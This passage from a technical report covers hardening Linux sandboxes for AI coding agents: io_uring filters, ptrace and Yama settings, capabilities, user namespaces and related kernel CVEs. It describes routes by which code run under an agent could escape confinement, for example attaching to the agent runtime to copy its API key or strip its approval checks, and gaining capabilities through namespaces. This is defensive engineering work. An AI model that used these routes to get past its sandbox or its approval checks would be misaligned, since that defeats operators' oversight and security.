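The setting has also reached older kernels. Ubuntu's *allow io_uring to be disabled in runtime* records the change as released for Ubuntu 20.04, 22.04 and 23.04.

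### Defaults in container software and distributions

Docker's documentation, in a copy from August 2026, lists `io_uring_setup`, `io_uring_enter` and `io_uring_register` as blocked by default. Docker's reason is that attackers can exploit io_uring vulnerabilities to break out of containers. containerd's source code includes a test that fails if the default profile allows any of the three calls. Google keeps a copy of that test in the code for its container operating system.

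Linux distributions differ more. In *RHEL*, Moyer says Red Hat at first compiled its kernel without io_uring because the interface was "still under very active development". He promised to reconsider the decision at each minor release.

Leaving the code out became harder when Linux 6.4 would not compile without io_uring. In *Enable IO_URING for RHEL*, Forbes recalled that the kernel's developers had long expected every system to include it, and he proposed turning it back on. The sysctl lets a distribution include the code but block programs from using it, and Moyer (2024), in *RHEL-only*, made this the default for Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 10. Red Hat's *mark io_uring tech preview* describes io_uring in RHEL 10 as a Technology Preview, a feature shipped for trial, and explains how to enable it for root or for all users.

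Choi, in *[PATCH] test_aio*, found that Ubuntu 24 leaves the setting at 0. RHEL 9 and Rocky Linux 9 set it to 2. If a developer runs a coding agent directly from a terminal on these systems, with no seccomp filter, the agent's programs can use io_uring on Ubuntu but not on the other two. If the same agent runs in a Docker container with the default profile, its programs cannot use io_uring on any of the three.

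### What stopped working

Choi noticed the difference when PostgreSQL's tests failed on RHEL 9 and Rocky Linux 9. The tests checked whether PostgreSQL had been compiled with io_uring support, but not whether the kernel allowed programs to use it. He proposed reading the sysctl and running the io_uring tests only if its value is 0. This fixes the failures on those distributions, but not failures in a container on Ubuntu, where the sysctl is 0 but Docker's filter still refuses the call. Trying to create a ring is a more reliable check.

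Container users had similar trouble. In *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*, a user of Docker 25.0.4 reported that a program failed with "operation not permitted" and objected that the profile allowed Linux's older asynchronous I/O interface but not io_uring. Docker Desktop 4.42.0 also blocked io_uring, and Krasikov wrote on Docker's forum that he could not restore it even by disabling the seccomp profile. Another user replied with a link to a Docker contributor's post that offered a corrected release.

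Some projects wrote their own profiles. In *seccomp_profile*, the developer osmith copied Docker's 850-line default profile into Osmocom, which makes open-source software for mobile networks, so that a second change could allow the io_uring calls. In *testenv*, osmith then did the same with the 1,148-line profile of Podman, a container engine similar to Docker.

Such a copy keeps the rest of the default filter, so it is much safer than running with no filter, but it does not pick up later changes to the original. For example, a profile copied before April 2026 lacks Docker's later rule against AF_ALG sockets until somebody adds it.

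A coding agent can hit any of these failures when it installs a database or runs a project's tests. If the program has a fallback, the agent may notice only that it runs more slowly. Otherwise the agent gets a permission error that it cannot fix from inside the sandbox.

### How the Linux 7.0 filters work

io_uring already had a way to restrict operations. A program could create a ring in a disabled state, register a list of allowed opcodes, and then enable the ring. This suits a program that wants to limit itself, for example before handing the ring to a less trusted part of its own code. It does not help a container engine, because the program that the engine wants to confine creates the ring and could simply leave out the restrictions. The list could also only allow or refuse an operation as a whole. It could not, for instance, allow internet sockets and refuse AF_ALG.

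In January 2026, Axboe proposed io_uring restrictions that apply to a whole task (the kernel's term for a thread), and he then added BPF filters. According to *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.c*, Linus Torvalds merged the work on 10 February. Leemhuis, who follows kernel development closely, noted that it was for Linux 7.0.

The new filters use classic BPF, the same small instruction set as seccomp. The kernel also has a more powerful successor, eBPF, but administrators often forbid it inside containers, explained Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*. Each filter belongs to one opcode. When a program submits a request, the kernel proceeds as follows:

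1. It reads the submission entry and checks that the opcode exists.
2. It prepares the request. If some of the arguments are in a structure elsewhere in the program's memory, the kernel copies them into its own memory.
3. It looks for filters attached to this opcode. If there are none, the request goes ahead.
4. It builds a short record with the program's label, the opcode, the entry's flags and, for some operations, selected arguments.
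5. It runs the filters on this record, the most recent first. A filter returns zero to deny the request and any other value to allow it. The first denial ends the process, and the program gets an "access denied" error as the result.
6. If every filter allows the request, the kernel carries it out with the data it copied in step 2.

The copy in step 2 avoids the race that affects seccomp's supervisors, because an io_uring filter checks the same copy that the kernel will use. The filter also doesn't need to know how the program laid out its data, because the kernel puts the selected arguments in fixed positions.

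A filter can be attached to a ring or to a task, according to *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, a manual page from liburing, the standard io_uring library. A filter on a ring covers only that ring, while a filter on a task covers every ring that the task creates afterwards. Child processes inherit the task's filter and can add their own, but a request must pass all of them, so a child can only tighten the limits. No process can remove a task's filter.

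An agent's runtime would register task filters before starting the shell, so that they also cover the compiler, the test suite and any program the agent writes. The order matters because the filters do not affect existing rings. As with seccomp, the caller needs either CAP_SYS_ADMIN or the no_new_privs flag.

Brauner (2026), who reviewed the patches, objected that filtering many opcodes would be cumbersome because he thought users would need a BPF program for every operation their kernel supports. Axboe replied that the old lists of allowed opcodes can now also apply to a task and pass to its children, and that checking a list adds much less overhead than running a BPF program. A runtime can therefore use a list to refuse whole operations and reserve filters for those whose arguments matter.

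The filters also have their own allowlist mechanism, a flag called `DENY_REST`. In the patch that Brauner reviewed, it denies every opcode that has no filter at the time the flag is set. Later filters can only tighten the rules, so they can't lift these denials. An operator therefore has to register filters for the allowed operations first and set the flag with the last of them.

### Allowing only internet sockets

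The manual page gives an example that limits the operation `IORING_OP_SOCKET`, which creates a socket, to the family AF_INET. That family covers only version 4 of the internet protocol, so a program using the filter could not create an IPv6 socket. A filter that allows both versions needs five instructions. In words, they are:

```
0  load the socket family (4 bytes, starting at byte 16 of the record)
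1  if it is 2 (AF_INET, for IPv4), go to 4
2  if it is 10 (AF_INET6, for IPv6), go to 4
3  return 0 (deny)
4  return 1 (allow)
```

To install it, the runtime sets no_new_privs, names `IORING_OP_SOCKET` as the opcode and registers the five instructions for its task. It also sets the expected argument size to 12 bytes, with 4 bytes each for the socket's family, type and protocol. If the expected size is larger than what the kernel supplies, the kernel refuses the filter and reports the correct size.

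Suppose a program the agent wrote queues a request for an IPv6 socket. The family is 10, so the filter jumps from instruction 2 to instruction 4, and the kernel creates the socket. If the program asks for an AF_ALG socket instead, the family is 38. Neither comparison matches, and instruction 3 denies the request. Unlike the seccomp filter against AF_ALG, this one does not need to check the architecture or the call number, because the kernel runs it only for the opcode it is attached to.

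The example still allows raw sockets, which let a sufficiently privileged program build its own network packets. To block them, the filter would also have to load the socket's type at byte 20, clear any option bits the program added to it, and accept only the types used for TCP and UDP.

It also refuses AF_UNIX sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. A test suite that queued a request for such a socket, perhaps to reach a local database, would get an error. An operator could allow these sockets by adding a comparison with 1, the number of the AF_UNIX family.

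Filtering io_uring operations does not affect a program that calls `socket` directly. To stop an agent from creating AF_ALG sockets while still allowing io_uring, an operator must write the rule twice, once for the ordinary calls and once for the queued operation, and keep the two consistent. A security module such as AppArmor avoids the duplication because it applies the same check to both.

### Limits of the filters

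The record contains extra arguments for only a few operations. For sockets, it has the three numbers used above. For opening files, it has the flags, the mode (the permissions for a new file) and some options for how the kernel resolves the path. It leaves out the file's name and the directory where the search starts. A filter can therefore let a program open files for reading but not for writing, but like a seccomp filter, it cannot limit the program to certain files or servers.

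An io_uring filter can only allow or deny a request. It cannot pass the request to a supervisor, as seccomp can. An operator who wants another process to inspect an agent's requests therefore still has to block io_uring and force programs to use ordinary system calls.

The larger problem is that the filters work inside io_uring. A seccomp rule against `io_uring_setup` stops a process before it can run any of the code behind that call. An io_uring filter runs after the kernel has created the rings, read the entry and prepared the request, so even a denied operation runs some of io_uring's code. In Kurmus and colleagues' terms, a filter removes some functions that carry out operations from the attack surface, but the functions that manage rings, requests and worker threads remain.

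Developers still find bugs in those shared parts. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23275* (20 March 2026) describes a race between code that resizes a ring and code that changes one of its flags, but does not say whether an attacker could use it to gain privileges. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PVD37V09* (2026) reports a more serious fault in the pool of worker threads, a use-after-free that allows local privilege escalation. In a use-after-free, the kernel continues to use memory it has already released. Anthropic's model Claude rated the fault as high severity, and the entry shows no rating from the kernel's maintainers or an outside security firm.

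Restrictions can sometimes keep a process away from such a bug. A program resizes a ring through `io_uring_register`, and the older kind of restriction can also refuse individual requests to that call, so an operator who never needed resizing could have refused it in advance. But as with seccomp, a list protects against an unknown bug only if the operator happened to refuse the feature that contains it. Refusing io_uring altogether keeps all of these bugs out of the agent's reach, and the operator doesn't have to predict which features contain them.

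The filters also add code, some of it written for unprivileged callers. The code that checks whether a BPF program is safe is adapted from seccomp's. Axboe therefore expected that developers had already examined it thoroughly, while Brauner wrote that he could not meaningfully review it. Reusing established code lowers the risk, but the adapted version has been used far less than the original.

### Adoption

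Axboe designed the filters mainly for container software and for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions. Neither seems to have adopted them yet. A copy of runc's *Changelog* lists a new seccomp option among the planned additions, but no io_uring filters. Docker's documentation from August 2026, half a year after the merge, still lists all three io_uring calls as blocked. An agent sandbox built on Docker or containerd also blocks them unless its operator changes the profile.

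Old kernels are one obstacle. RHEL 10, for instance, uses a kernel based on Linux 6.12, which lacks the filters, so a container engine that allowed io_uring on Linux 7.0 would still have to block it on such systems. This is feasible, since Docker's profile already makes its `ptrace` rule depend on the kernel version. The engine would also have to decide which io_uring operations an ordinary container needs and keep that list consistent with its seccomp profile.

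For most agents, there is little reason to take on that work, because compilers, shells and version control do not depend on io_uring, and many programs that can use it can also fall back on a slower method. The filters are more useful to an operator whose agent has to run a database or server that needs io_uring, on a machine with Linux 7.0 or later. That operator can allow the operations the program uses and refuse the rest, but the agent can still reach io_uring's shared code.

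## ptrace and access to other processes' memory

A filter on system calls or io_uring requests limits what a process can do through the kernel. The filter offers little protection if the process can take over another one that has no filter. Linux allows this under some conditions through `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers rely on.

### What a tracer can do

In the Linux man page *ptrace(2)*, the controlling process is the "tracer" and the thread it controls is the "tracee". Tracing can begin when a child process requests tracing by its parent, usually just before loading a new program, or when the tracer attaches to a running process.

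If an agent runs `strace grep -r timeout src`, `strace` starts `grep` as its tracee, and the kernel stops `grep` each time it enters or leaves a system call. At these stops, `strace` reads the call's number, arguments and result from the registers, prints them and lets `grep` continue.

While the tracee is stopped, the tracer can read and change its memory and registers, including which instruction runs next. It can also replace the tracee's next system call, or skip the call and supply its own result. gVisor once used this method to intercept the system calls of the programs inside it. The kernel still checks the tracee's calls against the tracee's privileges and seccomp filter, not the tracer's.

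### Which processes may trace which

Before one process may attach to another, the kernel goes through these checks:

1. If both threads belong to the same process, the kernel allows access without further checks.
2. The caller's user and group IDs must match all of the target's: real, effective and saved. A set-user-ID program such as `sudo` fails this test.
3. The target must be "dumpable". This attribute also governs whether the kernel may write the process's memory to a file after a crash. The kernel clears it for programs that start with extra privileges, and a program can clear it for itself, as `ssh-agent` does to protect the keys it holds.
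4. The caller must be in the same user namespace as the target and have at least the same capabilities.
5. Any other active security module, such as SELinux or Yama, must agree.

A caller that has CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace passes checks 2, 3 and 4 regardless.

Root in a default Docker container has the same user ID as root on the host, but Docker removes most of its capabilities. Check 4 therefore prevents it from attaching to a host process that has root's full set, even if an operator lets the container see the host's processes.

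The kernel makes these checks at two levels. "Attach" covers the more dangerous operations, including tracing another process and writing to its memory. "Read" covers less dangerous ones, such as reading a process's initial environment variables. Checks 1 to 4 apply to both levels, but Yama restricts only "attach" operations.

### Yama's four settings

Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* explains the reason for the module with an attack on a desktop user. Someone who takes over the user's chat program can attach to the browser or to open SSH sessions, because all of them run under the same account, and collect more credentials from their memory. Yama narrows this through a machine-wide setting, `kernel.yama.ptrace_scope`:

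| Value | Who may attach | What an ordinary user can debug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any process that passes the other checks | Any of the user's own dumpable processes |
| 1 (default) | The target's ancestors, a process the target has named, or a holder of CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Programs started from the debugger |
| 2 | Only a holder of CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Nothing |
| 3 | No process | Nothing, and neither can root |

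Under value 1, a program can name one other process that may trace it. Firefox and Chromium do this for their crash handlers. Root can lower the setting from 1 or 2, but value 3 stays in force until the machine restarts.

### An agent's tools and its runtime

On a developer's laptop, the agent's runtime runs under the same user account as every program the agent starts, and it holds the API key in memory. Its code also decides which commands need the user's approval and how to restrict them. With `ptrace_scope` set to 0, a malicious build script could attach to the runtime, copy the key, or change the code so that it no longer asks for approval. If the runtime has no filter, the script could also make it open files and start programs that the script's own sandbox forbids.

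Value 1 prevents this because a process can attach only to its descendants, and the shell is a descendant of the runtime. Two agents under the same account cannot attach to each other either. The agent can still run its own programs under a debugger.

But value 1 does not protect secrets in environment variables, a common place for API keys. The file `/proc/PID/environ` contains the variables that the process with that ID received when it started. Reading it requires only the "read" level, so Yama doesn't restrict it even at value 3. Even if the runtime removes its key from the environment it passes to the shell, a command in that shell can still read the runtime's own copy. The runtime can prevent this by clearing its dumpable attribute, which blocks both levels of access.

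User namespaces create another gap, because a process has all capabilities, including CAP_SYS_PTRACE, over any user namespace that its own user created from the process's current namespace. If a program sandboxes itself in a new user namespace, the same user's processes outside it can therefore attach to it despite values 1 and 2. This doesn't help an agent's tools inside such a namespace attach to the runtime outside, but an unconfined agent could attach to other programs on the laptop that sandbox themselves this way.

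A separate PID namespace protects the runtime more completely. Tools inside it have no process ID for the runtime, and if the sandbox also mounts a fresh `/proc`, they find no files for it there. The tools can still trace one another freely. This works only if the runtime stays outside the namespace. If an operator puts the runtime and its tools in one container under one account, they share a PID namespace, and the runtime again depends on Yama and the dumpable attribute. Granting that container CAP_SYS_PTRACE to make a debugger work would defeat both, unless the operator has set Yama's `ptrace_scope` to 3.

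### Other routes to the same memory

A process can reach another's memory or open files without calling `ptrace`, and a seccomp rule against that call alone leaves the other routes open:

| Route | What it gives | Does Yama apply? | Calls a seccomp filter can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ptrace` | Full control | Yes | `ptrace` |
| `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev` | Copies memory from or to another process | Yes | Both, by number |
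| `/proc/PID/mem` | The process's memory as a file | Yes | None without breaking ordinary file access |
| `pidfd_getfd` | A copy of a file or connection that another process has open | Yes | `pidfd_getfd` |
| `/proc/PID/environ` | The initial environment variables | No | None without breaking ordinary file access |

A seccomp filter cannot distinguish the two files from others because it has no access to file names. The kernel's checks on user IDs, the dumpable attribute and capabilities apply to every route in the table.

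The kernel always permits a process to use these interfaces on its own memory, so none of these checks helps there, and the only one of these defences that can help is removing the interface. CVE-2016-5195, known as Dirty COW, was a race in the kernel's memory code that let ordinary users write to memory they should only have been able to read. Docker lists it among the bugs that containers did not fully stop. On some systems, the filter against `ptrace` and a read-only `/proc/self/mem`, the file for a process's own memory, gave partial protection.

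### Docker's ban on ptrace

The `ptrace` code itself has had exploitable bugs. CVE-2014-4699 could allow local privilege escalation. Docker lists it among the vulnerabilities that never affected its containers, citing the protection of AppArmor, the seccomp filter and the lack of CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

The third layer, withholding CAP_SYS_PTRACE, is weak because a process needs that capability only to trace other users' processes. In *Why strace doesn't work in Docker*, Evans found that `strace` worked on her own processes on her laptop without it. Inside a container, adding the capability made `strace` work, but it kept working after she dropped the capability. Docker's seccomp filter had been blocking `strace`, and granting the capability had made the filter allow the `ptrace` call.

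Before Linux 4.8, a seccomp filter had to block `ptrace` because a process could use it to bypass the filter. When a traced process made a system call, the kernel ran the filter first and then stopped the process for its tracer. The tracer could replace the approved call with a different one, which the kernel ran without checking it against the filter. Two cooperating processes inside a sandbox could therefore make calls that the filter blocked for both of them. The flaw was well documented, and Cook noted in a commit adding tests for it that the standard advice was to block `ptrace` in any filter. This made it harder to debug programs inside containers.

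Cook (2016), in *[PATCH 00/14] run seccomp after ptrace*, reversed the order. The tracer now acts first, and the filter then checks the call the kernel is about to run. If the tracer asks the kernel to skip the call, there is nothing left to check. The same hole existed when a filter deliberately handed a call to a tracer with the TRACE verdict, so the kernel now runs the filter again after the tracer finishes.

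Under the new order, calls that the filter would refuse reach the tracing code first. Cook argued that this adds nothing to the attack surface, because a process could already reach that code through any call the filter allowed. The change also made filters easier to debug, since the kernel now notifies a tracer of a call before the filter kills the process for it.

Linux still provides one intentional way for a tracer to suspend a tracee's seccomp filters. The tracer must have CAP_SYS_ADMIN and no seccomp restrictions of its own, so an agent under a filter cannot use it.

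### What the default profiles allow today

Tiigi (2018) changed Docker's profile in *seccomp* to allow `ptrace` on kernels 4.8 and later, starting with Docker 19.03. `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev` stayed blocked until 2021, when clubby789 pointed out in *Enable `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev` for kernel > 4.8* that they had been blocked for the same reason as `ptrace` and seemed to have been overlooked.

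Docker's profile code allows `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev`, along with `ptrace`, on Linux 4.8 and later, and containerd's profile of February 2026 has the same rule. Docker's documentation still lists the first two as blocked, on the grounds that dropping CAP_SYS_PTRACE already prevents their use. It does not, because a process needs the capability only for targets that fail the ordinary checks, as with `ptrace`. An operator who relies on the documentation would wrongly conclude that the tools in a container cannot read one another's memory.

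The old protection against CVE-2014-4699 is therefore largely gone. Since `strace` works in a default container, an agent there could probably reach a new bug in the tracing code. An operator whose agents never use a debugger can restore the ban with a custom profile, which should refuse all three calls.

### CVE-2026-46333

Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026) describes a logic flaw in the ptrace access check, present since Linux 4.10. The flaw let any local user read protected files or run commands as root on several major distributions. Qualys, a security company, rated the impact as severe, and OSV's database entry, *CVE-2026-46333* (2026), gives a severity of 7.1 out of 10.

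The kernel stores the dumpable attribute with a process's memory. An exiting process releases its memory before the kernel closes its files, and in that interval the kernel skipped the dumpable check. If a privileged program had already switched to the attacker's user ID, no other check stopped the attacker from using `pidfd_getfd` to copy files and connections that the program had opened as root. Qualys wrote exploits for three set-user-ID or set-group-ID programs and for `accounts-daemon`, a background service that runs as root.

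Several restrictions bear on the attack, with different results:

- **Yama at value 1** did not stop it, because the attacker had started the privileged program and was therefore its parent. Value 2 blocked the public exploits, since the attacker lacked CAP_SYS_PTRACE.
- **A seccomp rule against `ptrace`** would have done nothing, as the exploits used `pidfd_getfd`. Docker and containerd refuse that call unless the container has CAP_SYS_PTRACE. A 2024 copy of the profile for Podman, kept by the Linux distribution CentOS, allows it.
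- **no_new_privs** would have removed the three set-user-ID and set-group-ID targets. It does not affect `accounts-daemon`, which is already running.
- **A PID namespace** would have limited the attacker to processes in the same container, where an agent often has root anyway.

An agent running directly under a developer's account, with neither a filter nor no_new_privs, was the most exposed. There was also little time to patch, because two exploits appeared on the day the fix became public, according to Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026). Jann Horn had proposed a patch for the same issue in 2020, the year Linux gained `pidfd_getfd`.

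### Debuggers for coding agents

Raising `ptrace_scope` to 2 restricts a coding agent more than Qualys' list of side effects suggests. The list includes attaching to running processes with `gdb -p` or `strace -p`, as well as crash reporters and tools that save and restore containers. But value 2 also prevents an ordinary user's child processes from requesting tracing, so `gdb ./program` and `strace ls` fail too. An agent debugging a crash would have to rely on print statements and log files.

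An operator can raise the setting to 2 while waiting for a kernel update and restore it afterwards. Qualys warns that lowering it requires a reboot, but the kernel documentation applies that limit only to value 3, and a reader who tried lowering it on Ubuntu 24.04 could go back from 2 to 1.

Value 1 suits most coding agents for everyday work. The agent can start a failing test under a debugger. The main limitation is that it can't attach to a server it started earlier from a different command. It can instead restart the server under the debugger, or have the server name the debugger as its permitted tracer.

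An operator who wants to keep ptrace_scope at 2 on the host can still give an agent a working debugger by running its tools in their own user namespace with CAP_SYS_PTRACE there. The capability then applies only to processes inside that namespace, so the tools cannot attach to the runtime as long as it stays outside. The drawback is that the agent's root-like privileges in the namespace let it reach parts of the kernel that an ordinary user could not.

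## Capabilities and user namespaces

The root-like privileges that an agent can hold inside a namespace are called capabilities. On traditional Unix systems, according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, processes running as root (user ID 0) skipped the kernel's permission checks, and all other processes had to pass them. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's privileges into capabilities, and the manual page now lists 41 of them. For example, a web server needs CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE to run on port 80, and a process needs CAP_SYS_MODULE to load a module (a piece of kernel code that Linux can add while it is running).

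Removing capabilities from an agent's processes shrinks the kernel attack surface, but user namespaces weaken this protection because they let an ordinary user pass many capability checks.

### The five capability sets

Capabilities belong to threads, and each thread has five sets of them:

| Set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Effective | The capabilities the kernel looks for when the thread attempts something |
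| Permitted | The most that the thread can put into its effective set |
| Inheritable | Capabilities the thread keeps when it starts a program whose file also lists them as inheritable |
| Bounding | A limit on what the thread can gain from the file of a program it starts |
| Ambient | Capabilities that an ordinary user's thread keeps when it starts an ordinary program |

Program files can carry capabilities too. When a thread loads a program with `execve`, the kernel combines the thread's sets with the file's:

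```
new permitted = (inheritable AND file's inheritable)
                OR (file's permitted AND bounding)
                OR new ambient
```

When a process executes a file, the kernel clears the process's ambient set if the file has capabilities or runs under another account, as set-user-ID programs do. Otherwise the set stays the same.

`ping` sends a kind of packet that ordinary users may not build. Distributions used to make it a set-user-ID program, so anyone who found a bug in it could become root. *Linux capabilities and when to drop all* (raesene, 2017) explains that they can instead attach CAP_NET_RAW to the file. When an ordinary user starts such a `ping`, the first and third parts of the formula are normally empty, and the second yields CAP_NET_RAW if the user's bounding set contains it. A bug in `ping` then gives an attacker only that capability.

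For root, the kernel treats the file's sets as full, and the formula shortens to inheritable OR bounding. A root process that gives up a capability therefore regains it the next time it starts a program, unless the capability is missing from both of those sets. Container engines remove capabilities from the bounding set for this reason. A thread needs CAP_SETPCAP to do so and cannot reverse it, and its children inherit the smaller set. The removal does not change the inheritable set, so the engine has to clear that as well.

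The bounding set also matters when the agent isn't root. Project Atomic (2016), a container software project, started a Docker container under an ordinary user ID and printed its capability sets. The effective set was empty, but the bounding set still held all of Docker's default capabilities. A process could regain those capabilities by running a set-user-ID program, if the container's files included one. Either an empty bounding set or the no_new_privs flag prevents this.

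### Docker's default set

Linux shows a thread's sets in the file `/proc/PID/status` as hexadecimal numbers, with one bit for each capability. raesene found the value `a80425fb` for root in a default Docker container. Its last digit, b, is 1011 in binary. Reading from the right, the ones stand for CAP_CHOWN, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE and CAP_FOWNER, and the zero for CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH, which Docker withholds. The whole number stands for 14 capabilities:

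| Capability | What it permits |
|---|---|
| CAP_CHOWN | Giving files to another user or group |
| CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | Reading, writing and executing files regardless of their permissions |
| CAP_FOWNER | Changing the permissions of other users' files |
| CAP_FSETID | Modifying a set-user-ID file without the kernel removing its mark |
| CAP_SETFCAP | Attaching capabilities to program files |
| CAP_MKNOD | Creating special files, such as those that represent devices |
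| CAP_SETUID, CAP_SETGID | Switching to any user or group |
| CAP_SETPCAP | Removing capabilities from the bounding set, or copying them from there to the inheritable set |
| CAP_KILL | Sending signals to other users' processes |
| CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE | Listening on network ports below 1024 |
| CAP_NET_RAW | Sending and receiving hand-built packets |
| CAP_SYS_CHROOT | Changing a process's root directory |
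| CAP_AUDIT_WRITE | Writing to the kernel's audit log |

Docker advises users to remove even these capabilities, except the ones their processes need. raesene singles out CAP_NET_RAW as potentially dangerous. Raw sockets let a process forge packets, which few coding agents have reason to do.

### What "drop all" breaks

Docker's option `--cap-drop=all` empties a container's capability sets. According to raesene, a container that runs as an ordinary user and has no set-user-ID programs should work without any capabilities. Compilers, test suites and version control run without them on developers' laptops, as do `pip` and `npm` when they install into the project's own folder.

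Dropping capabilities mainly breaks the installation of system packages. An installer such as Debian's `apt` runs as root, assigns files to the accounts that will use them and changes their permissions. Addinn Group's training exercise *Lab* demonstrates that root cannot change a file's owner without CAP_CHOWN. The installer also needs CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE to write into directories that belong to other accounts, and CAP_FOWNER to set permissions on files it no longer owns. `apt` switches to an unprivileged account for downloads, which requires CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID. Installing a package that contains a program like `ping` may also require CAP_SETFCAP.

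Root without capabilities may also be unable to edit the project's files. If the operator mounts a repository owned by the developer's account, the kernel applies the same file permission checks to the agent's root as to any other user.

`execve` fails with a permission error if a file's capabilities are set to take effect immediately and the bounding set lacks one of them. `ping` can fail this way even when the agent runs it as an ordinary user. The kernel blocks these programs because a program that doesn't manage its own capabilities could misbehave if it ran with fewer than it expects.

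An operator can avoid most of this by installing system packages when building the container image, then running the agent as an ordinary user with an empty bounding set. If the agent must install packages itself, the operator can drop all capabilities and add back CAP_CHOWN, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, CAP_FOWNER, CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID, which still removes more than half of the default set. Red Hat writes that most containers can safely do without CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID, but an agent that uses `apt` or `sudo` needs them.

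### CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH and the early Docker breakout

Docker now starts with no capabilities and adds those that containers usually need. Versions before 1.0 instead removed a fixed list of capabilities, which didn't include CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH.

CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a process read any file regardless of its permissions, as CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE does. It also permits `open_by_handle_at`, which opens a file without using a path and so gets around a mount namespace. The container's files and the host's were often on the same filesystem, and in 2014 a researcher showed that root in a container could read the host's password file. Docker closed the hole by switching to an allowlist of capabilities.

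### CAP_NET_ADMIN and the SMC-D bug

CAP_NET_ADMIN covers firewall rules, routing tables and network interfaces. Docker withholds it from containers and says this protected them from three bugs (CVE-2016-3134, CVE-2016-4997 and CVE-2016-4998) in the code that replaces firewall tables.

A more recent example is CVE-2026-72018. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that XBOW, a company with an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, discovered it in SMC-D. SMC-D lets virtual machines on IBM's Z mainframes exchange data through shared memory. For years it could not run on a typical x86 machine, and few people examined it. Developers then restructured it and added a virtual device that connects a machine to itself, which made it usable on any x86 computer. The bug allows a stray write of only 16 bytes, but XBOW's system used that to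 gain root access. It has a severity of 7.8 out of 10, and kernel developers patched it in July 2026. XBOW held back the technical details.

An attacker needs system-wide CAP_NET_ADMIN. In Docker's default setup, containers share the host's user namespace, so a capability the operator grants to a container also applies on the host. The container's network namespace limits which interfaces a process in the container can configure, but a check for the system-wide capability still succeeds.

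Anthropic's reference container for Claude Code has a built-in firewall. A copy of its configuration on GitCode, a code-hosting site, adds CAP_NET_ADMIN and CAP_NET_RAW so that the container can set up the firewall from inside. An unofficial Claude Code Devcontainer Guide drops all capabilities, then adds back those two along with CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID for `sudo`. An agent running as an ordinary user doesn't hold these capabilities, but they remain in its bounding set, so it could gain them through a flaw in `sudo` or in the script that `sudo` runs. The firewall limits where an agent can send stolen data, but the capabilities needed to set it up expose more of the kernel to an agent that gains them.

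An operator can combine a firewall with a container that has no capabilities by enforcing the firewall from outside the container. The tool clawker, which runs agents in containers, does this with a separate control program that attaches the network rules to the agent's cgroup and sends the agent's traffic through a proxy.

### CAP_SYS_ADMIN, "the new root"

CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers far more than any other capability. With it, a process can mount filesystems, enter other namespaces, change a container's device access rules and administer many device drivers. The manual page says it can plausibly be called "the new root", because so many kernel checks depend on it and so many programs need it.

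Kernel developers have made some of CAP_SYS_ADMIN's powers available through narrower capabilities. Linux 5.8 added CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON, and 5.9 added CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE for tools that save and restore running programs. An operator whose agent needs to profile programs can grant CAP_PERFMON alone. For compatibility, CAP_SYS_ADMIN still permits everything it did before the split, so the new capabilities help only operators who switch to them.

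### How a user namespace hands out capabilities

A user namespace has its own user IDs, group IDs and capabilities. An ordinary user can create one and be root inside it. Suppose a program that an agent wrote asks for a new user namespace and a new network namespace at the same time. According to the manual page *user_namespaces(7)*, the following happens:

1. The kernel creates the user namespace first and gives the program a complete set of capabilities there. Since Linux 3.8, this has not required any privilege.
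2. The kernel creates the network namespace and records the new user namespace as its owner.
3. The program maps its own user ID to 0 inside the namespace. Without this step, it would normally lose the capabilities as soon as it loaded another program.
4. When the program changes a network setting, the kernel looks up the owner of the network namespace and checks for CAP_NET_ADMIN there. The program has it, so the kernel makes the change.

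Outside the namespace, the program still has only the agent's ordinary rights. When it opens a file, the kernel translates its user ID back to the original one before checking permissions, so being root inside doesn't let it read the host's password file. It also can't control resources that have no namespace, so it can't set the system clock, load a module itself, create a device or mount a filesystem from a disk. It can mount several kinds of virtual filesystem, including `tmpfs`, which keeps files in memory, and, since Linux 5.11, `overlayfs`, which combines directories into one.

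The namespace confines the effects of these operations, but the host kernel still carries them out. A firewall rule that applies only to the program's private network passes through the same parsing code as a rule for the whole machine. In Kurmus and colleagues' terms, a capability check is a barrier. Any user who can create namespaces can pass it if the kernel accepts a capability from the namespace that owns the resource, but not if the kernel requires the capability in the initial user namespace. The second kind of check is why an ordinary user could not exploit the SMC-D bug by creating a namespace.

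Dropping a process's capabilities doesn't stop it from getting a full set inside a new user namespace, even if its bounding set is empty. The no_new_privs flag doesn't prevent this either, because it limits only what a process gains by running another program. An operator who uses `--cap-drop=all` also has to stop the agent from creating user namespaces, or the agent can still reach much of the kernel code that the option was meant to close off.

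### Bugs that namespaces exposed

According to Docker's documentation, unprivileged user namespaces caused a "huge increase in the attack surface" by giving ordinary users legitimate access to calls such as `mount` that only root could use before. Developers had written the code behind those calls assuming that callers were trusted. The documentation lists 14 resulting vulnerabilities from 2013 to 2016. Docker's default seccomp filter protects its containers from these by stopping their processes from creating namespaces.

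CVE-2016-3134 is in that group, and Docker also lists it among the bugs that withholding CAP_NET_ADMIN blocks. An ordinary user could get that capability from a user namespace, so withholding it from a container protects against such bugs only if the filter also refuses new user namespaces.

CVE-2022-0492 was a missing permission check, not a memory error. In version 1 of the cgroup interface, a file called `release_agent` names a program that the kernel runs with full root privileges on the host when a cgroup becomes empty. Until it was fixed, the kernel didn't check that whoever wrote to this file had CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the initial user namespace, so a process that was root only in its own namespace could escape from a container. Docker's default seccomp filter, AppArmor and SELinux each blocked the attack, but containers without any of these were exposed.

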